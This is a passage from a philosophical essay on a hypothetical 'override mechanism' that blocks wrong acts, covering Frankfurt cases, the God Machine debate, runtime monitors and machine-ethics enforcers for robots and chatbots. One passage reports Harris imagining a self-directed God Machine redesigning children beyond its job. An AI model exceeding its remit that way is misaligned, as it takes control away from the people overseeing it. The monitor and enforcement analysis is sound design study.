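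This is not a moral dilemma, because each of them could permissibly keep quiet. Silencing all three would satisfy the blocking condition but breach non-interference, since any one of them could have played without disturbing the other two. Judging all three as if the mechanism were switched off would consistently find them all in the wrong, but the same method allowed the woman to kill her former husband for nothing.

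A rule of priority would break the circle. For instance, if Ana had booked the courtyard, she might be entitled to play even if she drowned Ben out, and the designer could then work out the other verdicts. But if none of the three has moral priority, no mechanism can satisfy both conditions.

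## Is an act that is let through really left untouched?

The woman on the station platform decides to hand the wallet in and gives it to the clerk at the ticket office. The override mechanism does nothing, so it meets the non-interference condition. But she might also want to have acted for her own reasons, to have been able to keep the wallet, to deserve some credit for returning it, and not to be under anybody's control.

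The condition protects none of these unless the designer adds something. Suppose she is returning the wallet out of kindness, and a device makes her hope for a reward instead, without changing anything about her walk. If the attempt a is just a movement, then M(s,a) = a and the device has met the condition. A designer can rule this out by counting the intention as part of a, which may be necessary anyway to distinguish the terror bomber from the tactical bomber. That won't protect her ability to do otherwise, her credit or her standing towards whoever runs the device, because these aren't parts of what she does. They depend at least partly on what would have happened if she had tried something else, and on who would have made it happen.

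### Jones and Black

Under the principle of alternative possibilities, people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false.

Frankfurt starts with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for what he does. But if he would have given in to the threat, yet acts entirely on the reasons he already had, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, because the threat had no influence on what he did.

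One could object that Jones might still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to make a particular decision. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and steps in only if Jones is going to decide differently. He can make any other decision impossible by using hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

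Frankfurt says Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Jones's inability to do otherwise doesn't explain what he did, since without Black he would have done the same thing for the same reasons. We normally accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because we assume it does explain the act. Frankfurt therefore rejects the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. He proposes a weaker one, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise.

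Some philosophers remain unconvinced. Besides the dilemma about prior signs, there is the "flicker of freedom" reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* presents. According to this reply, it was still up to Jones whether to produce the sign that would have triggered the intervention, so he did have an alternative, though a thin one. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who already believes the principle. She thinks free will is compatible with determinism, so she is not defending the view that responsibility requires an undetermined will.

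The freaky mechanism intervenes before a wrong decision, so it leaves the woman only a flicker of freedom. An override mechanism that waits for an attempt leaves her much more. She can decide to steal the wallet and start sliding it into her coat, but she can't finish. Even someone who accepts the principle of alternative possibilities could therefore hold her responsible for not trying to steal.

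### The freedom to fall

The dispute between John Harris and Persson and Savulescu began with a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) takes the line to mean that even God could not have made us both free and unable to fall. He argues that "There is no virtue in doing what you must," because if we can't choose badly, we aren't choosing to be good either.

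In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu replied to the charge that moral enhancement interferes with freedom. They later added the "freaky mechanism", which works like Black in Frankfurt's thought experiment but intervenes only to prevent wrong decisions. They said that you still deserve praise for a right decision if the mechanism does not intervene. Harris answered that the issue was liberty, not praise. He compared your situation to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked, which you are certainly not free to leave.

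Persson and Savulescu accept that you aren't free to leave, but say you still stay freely, because you deliberate just as you would if the door were open. They then change the example so that you have no idea whether the door is locked. You could check, but you don't bother because you want to stay anyway. Since you freely refrain from checking, they think it would be peculiar if the lock determined whether you stay freely.

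This is persuasive about staying, but it doesn't show that a person is free to leave. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, cites John Locke, who used a locked room to make this distinction three centuries earlier. Locke's man stays voluntarily because he likes the company, but he is not at liberty to go. The two sides largely agree about the man's situation and disagree about which part of it to call freedom. A designer can accept both descriptions, since people can do right willingly while the mechanism is idle and still not be free to do wrong.

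Harris also argued that anyone who gives up the principle of alternative possibilities must give up "ought implies can". Persson and Savulescu deny this. They claim that you might have a duty to stay in the locked room, not to leave it, and you can stay even though you can't do anything else. Likewise, because the override mechanism never blocks a permissible act, the agent can always do what she ought, unless she is in a strict moral dilemma.

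Persson and Savulescu concede that the freaky mechanism takes away your freedom, and even your ability, to decide to do wrong and to act on that decision. They consider neither the mechanism nor the God Machine a moral enhancement.

Harris used this concession against Persson and Savulescu. In 2008 they had argued that one malicious person with a weapon of mass destruction could kill millions, so moral enhancement would have to ensure that nobody did, and would have to be compulsory. An enhancement that only strengthens people's motives can't ensure that, and the God Machine, which can, isn't an enhancement by their own account. This is a fair complaint about their programme, but the concession makes the non-interference condition easier to meet, because a device that only blocks wrong acts can leave alone the motives of people who were going to behave well anyway, whereas a drug that made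 everyone more sympathetic would alter them.

Harris's other reply is that we can lose an ability without finding out. Suppose someone has secretly cancelled your passport. He thinks it would be odd to say that no harm has been done, even if you never try to travel, since the reassurance the passport gives you is now an illusion. He says the same about a case in which the God Machine substitutes sugar pills for the painkillers that seriously ill people have hoarded so they can end their lives if they need to. He also imagines the machine erasing his Italian while he sleeps. He thinks he would have lost something even if he died before he had occasion to speak it.

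These examples are good evidence that an ability can matter to someone who never uses it. But travelling and speaking Italian are normally permissible, and many people think the same of ending one's life in such circumstances. An override mechanism could not cancel your passport if you were entitled to travel. Nor could it remove Harris's Italian to stop him lying to a policeman in Rome, because he would then be unable to use it permissibly. It would have to block only the lie. People under the mechanism would keep general abilities of this kind and lose only the opportunity to use them wrongly. The passport example doesn't show that this narrower loss matters, so Harris needs a further argument.

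### Choosing wrongly and acting wrongly

"Freedom to fall" can mean the freedom to choose wrongly or the freedom to act wrongly. Jonathan Pugh draws this distinction in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* and finds that Harris sometimes writes about one and sometimes about the other. Pugh illustrates the distinction with the Ludovico technique, the aversion therapy given to Alex, a violent young man in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. After the therapy, Alex feels sick whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone, and he can't go through with it. Pugh says this restricts what Alex can do but not what he can choose. A revised technique that changed Alex's feelings so that he never decided on violence would restrict his choices.

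In this respect at least, a mechanism that waits for attempts is like the original technique, and the freaky mechanism is like the revised one. But the designer may not be able to choose between them, because a mechanism that blocks every wrong act must also prevent wrong decisions. How much freedom it leaves therefore depends on whether the moral theory condemns decisions.

The two freedoms are also connected. Pugh points out that we choose in light of what we believe we can do. A woman who has lived under the mechanism since childhood might never consider keeping a lost wallet, because she believes she can't. The mechanism would never have altered one of her decisions, but her knowledge of it would have narrowed the options she considers.

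Pugh suggests that Harris's underlying concern is having choices that make a difference to the world. Some choices make no difference under a replacing version of the mechanism. Suppose the man at the shallow pond willingly wades in to save the drowning child. If he had tried to walk on, the mechanism would have made him rescue her. She would have lived whatever he decided, so on this reading of Harris he is not responsible for her rescue in the way that matters.

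That seems too harsh. If a second lifeguard is ready to dive in whenever the first one hesitates, the swimmer will survive either way, but we still thank the first one for the rescue. The comparison isn't exact, because the lifeguard could have stayed in his chair and the man at the pond couldn't have stayed on the bank. But it suggests that someone can be responsible for a rescue that would have happened without him. Pugh mentions a view on which an agent is responsible if he controls whether he performs the act himself or something else brings it about, and both the lifeguard and the man at the pond have that control.

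His other choices still make a difference. The woman on the platform can leave the wallet where it is or hand it in, and whether the owner gets it back today may depend on which she does. The mechanism cancels the effect of her choice only when she chooses to do something wrong.

### Credit for not committing murder

People know about the God Machine, whereas Frankfurt's Jones doesn't know about Black. In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young argues that this knowledge affects praise. He says that people in our world deserve praise for refraining from grossly immoral acts because they are aware that they could have done otherwise. People who know about the God Machine know that they couldn't have, so it seems that they cannot justifiably praise themselves or one another for not committing murder.

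*Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (Diéguez and Véliz, 2017) uses Aristotle's picture of virtue to argue that a truly virtuous person, who feels no temptation and doesn't even consider evil options, is freer for it. Suppose a retired teacher has never thought of killing her neighbour. If she deserves praise for sparing him, it is because she is the kind of person to whom murder doesn't occur, not because she knows she could have killed him. Switching on a machine that blocks unethical acts, even one that everybody knows about, therefore doesn't reduce the praise she deserves. Nor does it if she deserves no praise, which is what most people would probably say.

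Young's objection works better for people who do think about the God Machine. Suppose a rich man has two nephews who will inherit his money. Both know about the machine, and neither poisons him. The elder would never have done it, but the younger would have if the machine had not made it pointless. By Frankfurt's revised principle, the younger deserves no credit, since he refrains only because he can't do otherwise. The elder is like the Jones who ignored the threat, and deserves whatever credit he would have deserved without the machine.

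But their uncle can't tell the difference between them. Twenty years of harmless Sundays would normally be decent evidence that both nephews were fond of him, or at least didn't want to kill him, but they aren't evidence of either when the machine would have stopped any attempt. The elder nephew may not be entirely sure of his own motives either. Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult for anyone to know whether Jones acted on the threat or on his own reasons. So even if people can still deserve credit, they may be unable to tell who does, which is close to what Young says.

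A third nephew would lose credit. Suppose, without the machine, he would have bought the poison, struggled with himself and thrown it away. With the machine running, he knows the plan is hopeless, so he never struggles. He does nothing wrong in either case, but with the machine he never has the chance to overcome the temptation.

The loss is limited, even on Young's view. He holds that a person is responsible only if she is aware of having at least one option that is morally better or worse than what she does. The woman with the wallet meets this condition because she could have left the wallet on the platform, which would have been permissible but less kind. Under the God Machine, people can also still earn credit by resisting the temptation to cheat on their taxes. The loss is much greater under a mechanism that enforces act consequentialism, because only one option is ever permissible,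 ties aside, and so nobody can succeed in doing anything better or worse than what they do.

### A master who never interferes

Whether she is free also depends on what other people could do to her. Sparrow borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kindly master who never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because his master could interfere at any moment. Sparrow thinks that everyone under the God Machine is in the same position, including people who never do anything wrong. The machine alters motives only to prevent grave wrongs, but the same techniques could control people's motives in general. He concludes that the machine takes away their freedom altogether, not just their freedom to fall.

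The argument depends on what the machine could do. Pettit's slave is unfree because his master could start interfering with anything he does. If the master were physically able to move only when the slave was about to commit a crime, he would be more like a policeman than a master. Similarly, a device that could only block wrong attempts would have no power over the woman's walk to the ticket office.

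However, the people who control the device might have that power. Two devices could carry out the same function M, even though a minister can change the settings of the first and nobody can alter the second. Both let the woman return the wallet, and both would stop her from keeping it. But if the minister decided that returning wallets was wrong, the first device would stop her from doing that too. She is at the minister's mercy only under the first device, so M alone doesn't determine whether the mechanism dominates her.

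Frankfurt says that a machine could do Black's job, or even natural forces "involving no will or design at all". Jones would be just as responsible for his decision. But if, through a freak of biology, our arms went numb whenever we tried to steal, Sparrow's objection would not apply, because nobody would have power over us. This helps to separate Sparrow's objection from the question of responsibility.

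If the device were sealed, no one could correct its mistakes. The elected assembly that Persson and Savulescu suggested could correct the God Machine's mistakes only if it could change what the machine does, and it would then have some of the master's power. This need not amount to domination, since Pettit objects to power that its holders can use arbitrarily, and voters might control the assembly well enough to prevent that. Persson and Savulescu make a related comparison with the law, which restricts people in decent states without making slaves of them. Sparrow is much less hopeful about who would end up using such technology, and thinks an authoritarian government would find it easier to make people docile than to make them good.

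Harris doubts that anyone could confine the device to its job. He says any God Machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow its programme. He imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and then engineering future children to have neither. A designer could prevent this by limiting the machine's powers instead of its thoughts, since a machine that can only stop people from acting cannot redesign their children. It could still block a permissible act by mistake, though, so a device that is unable to interfere with permissible acts must also be unable to misjudge them.

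Even a perfect, sealed device has to examine the woman's intention to find out that it is innocent. Persson and Savulescu answer the complaint that monitoring everyone's mind violates a right to privacy by saying that an omniscient God would violate the same right, and nobody complains about that. If God can know everything and still be perfectly good, perhaps there is no such right. But many people would rather be known by God than by a government-owned computer, because governments misuse what they learn. A device that reported to nobody would remove most of that worry, but it would still have to examine her intention.

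### Little Alex

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects to moral enhancement partly because of what happens to Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, which he calls the "Little Alex" problem. According to Pugh, Hauskeller worries that people who engineer how someone thinks and feels gain control over him. People would then become means to the end of morality instead of ends in themselves.

This is a serious objection to what a replacing mechanism does to the people it corrects, but it is less clear that it applies to acts the mechanism lets through. In the novel, Alex's treatment affects more than his violence, because he can no longer enjoy the classical music he loves. The Ludovico technique therefore fails the non-interference condition. The woman with the wallet has had no treatment. If the mechanism's existence puts her under someone else's control, it does so for the reason Sparrow gives,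 which is that somebody could use it on her.

In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), John Danaher replies to Hauskeller that moral freedom is probably not good in itself but works more like a catalyst, making good acts better and bad acts worse. On this view, a murderer's freedom adds nothing good to the murder. Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement has to undermine moral freedom.

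Danaher's first point is a good answer to the claim that we should put up with evil for the sake of freedom, but it makes it harder to say that the device leaves good acts untouched. If freedom makes good acts better, a device that took away the relevant kind of freedom would make good acts less valuable, even though it let them all through. The woman would return the wallet exactly as before, but her act would be worth less. Whether this happens depends on which kind of freedom is relevant. If it is the freedom to act on one's own reasons, as Frankfurt's argument suggests, a device that does not intervene leaves it intact. If it includes the ability to do wrong successfully, as Harris thinks, the device removes it from everyone.

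### Which kinds of "untouched" are possible?

Suppose the non-interference condition were strengthened to require that everything about a permissible act be just as it would have been without the mechanism. No function M could meet both this stronger condition and the blocking condition. Without the mechanism, the woman could have kept the wallet. M has to specify what would happen if she tried to keep it, and it can't specify that she would succeed.

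| What might stay as it was | Is this compatible with M? |
|---|---|
| What she does | Yes, the non-interference condition guarantees it |
| Her reasons | Yes, if the device leaves her intentions alone and knowing about it doesn't change them |
| Her ability to try to do wrong | Yes if the device waits for an attempt, no if it prevents the decision |
| Her ability to succeed in doing wrong | No |
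| Credit for doing more than morality requires | Yes, if more than one option is permissible |
| Credit for not doing wrong | Yes if Frankfurt is right and she would have refrained anyway |
| Freedom from domination | Only if nobody can use or alter the device arbitrarily |
| Not having her intentions examined | No, if the verdict depends on them |

A different kind of device could preserve even her ability to succeed in doing wrong, because the blocking condition requires only that no wrong attempt does succeed. A computer that predicted people's choices could switch itself off for everyone who was going to behave well, much like the God who practises selective freedom. The woman could then pocket the wallet and get away with it, though she won't. If the computer's predictions were always right, it would meet both conditions without being ready to stop her, whereas M is always ready to.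 But if it predicted her choice wrongly, it could not then stop her, and it would still have to read her mind before switching itself off.

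## Could the mechanism be written as rules that a machine carries out?

An override mechanism needs a procedure for deciding which actions to block, whether it waits for attempts or predicts choices. Computer scientists have studied a smaller version of this problem. To run a program they don't trust, they can put a second program, called a monitor, between it and the machine. The monitor inspects each action before it takes effect and can intervene.

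### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, set two requirements for a monitor. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed. Write σ for the sequence of actions a program attempts, τ for the sequence the monitor lets out, and OK(σ) for "σ obeys the policy". For every σ, the monitor must produce a τ such that

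OK(τ); and

if OK(σ), then τ ≅ σ,

where ≅ means "is equivalent to". Soundness corresponds to the blocking condition, in the form that also requires the fallback to be permissible. Transparency corresponds to the non-interference condition. Here too, soundness is easy alone, because a monitor that lets nothing out can enforce any policy that permits inaction.

The match is exact only if we treat each act separately. In the theory, σ is a whole run of behaviour, and transparency protects a run only if all of it is obedient. If a woman tries to steal a wallet on Monday, a transparent monitor could stop her from buying bread on Tuesday, because her run already contains an attempted theft. The non-interference condition would not allow this. A designer could treat every act as its own run, but the monitor would then need another record of the past to enforce rules about sequences, such as a rule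 that borrowed money must be repaid.

The designer also has to decide which runs count as equivalent (≅). On some systems, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, so a monitor may drop the second command. Opening two files in a different order may also be harmless. These decisions determine what "untouched" means, and the theory requires only that equivalent runs get the same verdict.

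### A monitor that can only halt

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. People wander nearby, and some fall into the water. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it may knock them in. The robot should obey a prohibition on knocking anyone into the water and a duty to pull out anyone who has fallen in. In one variation, people in the river can't climb out but don't drown, so the duty has no deadline.

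Suppose a monitor can only let the robot continue or shut it down. It can enforce the prohibition by shutting the robot down just before a step that would knock someone into the river. But it can't enforce the open-ended duty to rescue the person in the river, because a running robot might still go back and so has never definitely failed. Shutting the robot down would prevent the rescue, but if the monitor leaves it running, it may keep delivering packages and never attempt the rescue.

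This is an instance of a general result that the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". More precisely, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

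The result holds because such a monitor can observe only the steps the program has taken so far. If a run would break the rule by ending at some point, the monitor has to stop it before that point, even if the program would have gone on to satisfy the rule. The monitor also has to reject every bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it would never stop that run. Any rule a monitor can enforce under these limits must be a safety property.

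The duty to rescue is a liveness property, meaning that any finite stretch of behaviour could still continue in a way that satisfies it. In Schneider's commercial example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the robot still can't enforce it. Suppose people drown after ten minutes. The rule "nobody stays in the water for more than ten minutes" has a definite moment of failure, but halting the robot doesn't stop time. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a computing resource. He notes that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps.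 But a monitor could enforce "never take ten steps without a rescue" by shutting the robot down after nine steps and leaving the person to drown.

A version of the override mechanism that stops actions has the same limitation, which is why it handles omissions so badly. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguishes goals that a system must always maintain, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it has to reach, such as parking. He argues that a system must pursue both together, because constraints alone do not ensure progress.

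### A monitor that can also edit

Ligatti and colleagues studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress individual actions and insert new ones. It resembles a version of the override mechanism that replaces actions. On the bridge, it can suppress the step that would knock someone in while letting the robot keep running, much as Hooker's fix would stop his household robot from wrecking the furniture but let it go on cleaning. It can also insert a rescue if it can control the robot well enough to carry one out.

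The difficulty is deciding when to insert the rescue. If the monitor inserts it as soon as someone falls in, everyone gets out. But the duty has no deadline, so a robot that was going to deliver its package first and then come back was already obeying the rule. The monitor can insert the rescue early and suppress the robot's own rescue later, so that the robot attempts "deliver, rescue" and the monitor outputs "rescue, deliver". This is transparent only if the designer counts the two orders as equivalent, and the person waiting for the package may not see them that way.

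Another technique is to hold actions back until they are safe to release. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for any apples they take. If someone takes apples before paying, the monitor suppresses the taking, waits for the payment and then releases both together. If the payment doesn't come next, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. This works well in a database, where nothing happens until the monitor releases it. It doesn't work on the bridge, because the monitor can't hold back someone's fall. It also can't hold back the robot's walk to the river until the rescue is complete, because the robot has to get to the river first.

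An edit automaton can hold actions back, which lets it enforce any property on runs that eventually end, as long as a computer can check whether a run obeys the property. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to runs that may never end. They proved that edit automata can also enforce some liveness properties, which refuted a common belief that monitors could enforce only safety properties. They also found that monitors can enforce every computable safety property except one, which every run violates, even a run with no actions. The function M fails in a strict moral dilemma for the same reason, since no output is acceptable.

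This extra power depends on a loose reading of "unchanged". In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that when a program follows the rule, the monitor must pass each action before it examines the next. Under this requirement, a monitor with no advance knowledge of what the program will do gains nothing from editing and can again enforce only safety properties. Suppose the run so far breaks the rule but a later action would repair it. The monitor has to change something now, because the program might stop here. If the program then takes the repairing action, the monitor has altered a run that, as a whole, followed the rule.

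The stricter requirement is closer to what most people would mean by leaving an act untouched, since a device that postpones a walk to the ticket office until tomorrow has interfered with it. Advance knowledge can help the monitor meet this requirement. Suppose again that people drown after ten minutes and that a rescue takes two. An inserting monitor can leave the robot alone for almost eight minutes and then take over if the robot hasn't started a rescue. Although the passage of time defeated the halting monitor, this one can wait safely because it has advance information that time will go on and that it will still be able to act. A robot that was going to rescue the person in time does so without interference.

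So the inserting monitor can enforce a duty with a deadline and leave obedient robots alone, because it can wait until the last moment to step in. If a duty has no deadline, the monitor must either step in at an arbitrary time, when the robot may have been about to act, or risk waiting forever. Many ordinary duties, such as repaying a friend "soon", have deadlines too vague to program.

### Rules for robots and chatbots

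The theory of monitors assumes that the policy has already been specified. Researchers on several recent projects in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, have tried to write a moral policy and build a system that enforces it.

Dargasz's robot starts with no moral rules. It learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off". These are default rules, so a higher-ranking rule can override them. A filter called a shield enforces the prohibition on pushing by removing forbidden moves from the robot's options. A neural network trained to carry out rescues takes control to fulfil the duty to rescue. The design uses separate parts to block wrong actions and to produce required ones.

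The rules conflict when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge in the robot's way. The robot can wait, and perhaps arrive too late, or rush across and risk pushing the second person in. It follows whichever rule ranks higher. The rules and their ranking come from a "moral judge", an outside authority that, after a mistake, tells the robot what it should have done and why. The program then adds the judge's rule, if it is new, and ranks it above the rules the robot was following. If the ranking doesn't settle a conflict, the robot chooses at random so that it doesn't get stuck.

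Dargasz points out that people's intuitions about the case may depend on how likely the robot is to push someone in and how likely the rescue is to succeed. A fixed ranking of rules can't reflect this. If the judge wants the robot to rush across when a collision is unlikely and to wait when one is almost certain, then after one correction of each kind the program would rank each rule above the other, making the ranking circular. The designer could avoid this by writing separate rules for likely and unlikely collisions, but would then need to specify how likely a collision must be before the robot should wait.

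Dargasz tested the design in simulated bridge worlds, with another program acting as the judge. She reports that the simulated robot learned the rules from corrections and acted on them, though the tests also exposed limitations. This is evidence that a machine can learn a judge's moral rules case by case, but whether those rules are right depends on the judge.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a related design that can wrap around almost any AI agent. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the agent proposes an act of one of those types, and a guard checks the proposal. If the guard blocks it, the agent may have to choose again. This is close to an override mechanism, because the agent can choose any act of a permitted type and the guard checks what it attempts.

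Their worked example is an imaginary therapy chatbot with two rules: protect private information and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module instructs the chatbot to protect it. The chatbot does nothing, which the guard allows because doing nothing reveals nothing. A "Moral Advisor", who could be a user or a committee of experts, then objects that the chatbot should have reported the danger. The moral module adds a rule to report such dangers and ranks it above the privacy rule.

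In this story, the guard correctly checked the chatbot's inaction against its rules, but the rules were inadequate. Such a guard can guarantee at most that nothing breaks the current rules, and people may discover only afterwards that a rule was missing.

Suppose the patient had also asked the chatbot not to intervene. The rule about reporting danger then conflicts with the rule about following wishes, and neither rule is ranked above the other. The moral module lists both reporting and not intervening as permissible and leaves the choice to the chatbot. The chatbot therefore always has a permitted option, but only because the module treats an unanswered moral question as permission. People who can't tell which of two duties is stronger would not usually conclude that they may neglect either one. Jahn and colleagues mention two small trial implementations, one for language models, and plan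 a full evaluation.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. Each rule has a default and may have exceptions. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot's default is to explain why he can't eat yet. If his glucose is low, the robot instead gives him an approved snack and informs a nurse.

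The robot's possible situations fall into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies. In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule applies, and corrective actions can return the robot to the respectful region. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and no action can return it to the respectful region. A separate program, the enforcer, detects critical situations and sends the robot the action that the rules require, which overrides the robot's planned action.

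Unlike an override mechanism, the enforcer responds to the situation, not to what the robot attempts. It gives the order about the snack whether the robot was going to refuse, go for a nurse or fetch the same snack anyway. The result is the same as M's if the rules are right that only one response is permissible. But if the robot had another acceptable plan, the enforcer interferes with it.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran the system on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it selected the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. They also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot. The expected actions came from the same nine rules, so the perfect score shows that the software applies the rules correctly but doesn't show whether the rules are ethical.

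To answer that question, they interviewed four researchers who had published on rules of this kind. The researchers found the rules generally clear and correct, and one of their suggested changes led to a new rule about patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about why the robot should not share a patient's data without consent. Two thought that this protects the patient's autonomy, and another thought that it reflects a legal requirement. The disagreement didn't affect what the robot does. But four researchers from the same field can't establish that nine rules cover everything that might go wrong in a rehabilitation centre, and the definition of the respectful region depends on the rules being complete. The enforcer can't detect a missing rule, because a wrong that no rule covers triggers nothing.

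### When no program can work out the verdict

These designs also assume that a machine can work out whether its rules apply. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show that this can be impossible even in principle. They construct a variant of the trolley problem in which a robot has two choices and one is clearly morally better. Nothing in the situation is random, yet no program can always work out which choice is better. They admit that the situation is artificial.

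Their argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. As a simpler illustration, suppose a technician is about to start a program on a hospital computer. The program will switch off the ventilators if it ever finishes, and do no harm if it runs for ever. Suppose also that starting it is wrong if and only if it would finish. To judge every case like this, whatever the program, the mechanism would have to solve the halting problem.

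No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program stops on that input. Suppose a program H could. We could use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. If we give D its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

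This contradiction refutes only the assumption that H exists, unlike the similar one about the man dropping a brick from a motorway bridge, which showed that no device could meet the specification. The hospital program still either finishes or doesn't, so starting it is either wrong or permissible, and M has a definite value. The halting problem therefore limits what machines can compute without making the mechanism incoherent.

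A time limit would ensure that the mechanism always reaches a decision, but not that the decision is always right. Suppose the mechanism simulates the program for a million steps and blocks the technician if the program finishes. If the program is still running at that point, the mechanism needs a default. Letting the technician go ahead breaches the blocking condition if the program would have finished on step 1,000,001. Stopping the technician breaches non-interference if the program would have run for ever. A longer limit settles more cases, but whatever limit the designer chooses, some programs will still be running when it is reached.

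Another option is to change what counts as wrong. On the evidence-relative view, it may be wrong to start a program that might switch off the ventilators, whatever the program would actually do. The mechanism could then reach a verdict without solving the halting problem, but it would enforce a different standard.

The mechanism could also let the technician start the program, monitor it as it runs, and stop it just before it switches off the ventilators. "The ventilators never go off" is a safety property, so even a monitor that can only halt programs can enforce it without predicting what the program will do. The patients would be safe, but if starting the program was itself wrong, the mechanism would already have allowed a wrong action.

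The proof applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A monitor with enough memory could in principle find out which. But the number of states doubles with every extra bit of memory, so for an ordinary computer the check could take longer than the age of the universe.

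### A detector that is 99 per cent accurate

Ordinary errors are likely to cause far more trouble than undecidable cases. Suppose people attempt 1,000,000 acts, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of wrong acts and 99 per cent of permissible ones. It catches 99 of the wrong acts, but it also misclassifies 9,999 of the 999,900 permissible ones.

| | Wrong acts | Permissible acts |
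|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

The mechanism blocks 10,098 acts, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are wrong. It makes 10,000 mistakes altogether, whereas a device that did nothing would make 100. The mechanism could still be better than doing nothing, since failing to stop a murder is much worse than briefly freezing someone who is chopping onions. But it doesn't leave ethical acts untouched, because it blocks 9,999 of them.

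The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because permissible acts are far more common than wrong ones. If the detector still caught 99 per cent of wrong acts, it could misjudge no more than about one permissible act in 10,000 for at least half of its interventions to be correct.

A second detector would help. If the mechanism blocked only acts that both detectors classified as wrong, and their errors were independent, it would stop about 98 wrong acts and 100 permissible ones, and miss two wrong acts instead of one. But the errors might not be independent. Two detectors that read the same brain signals could both misclassify a surgeon's intention to cut a patient open as an intention to stab him.

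Limiting the mechanism to grave wrongs makes it easier to specify but makes false alarms a bigger problem. If only one act in a million is gravely wrong, the same detector will almost certainly flag that act, along with about 10,000 others that are not gravely wrong. Grave wrongs may be easier to recognise, because someone planning a murder may show clearer signs than someone planning a small lie. But for half of its interventions to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm for only about one act in a million.
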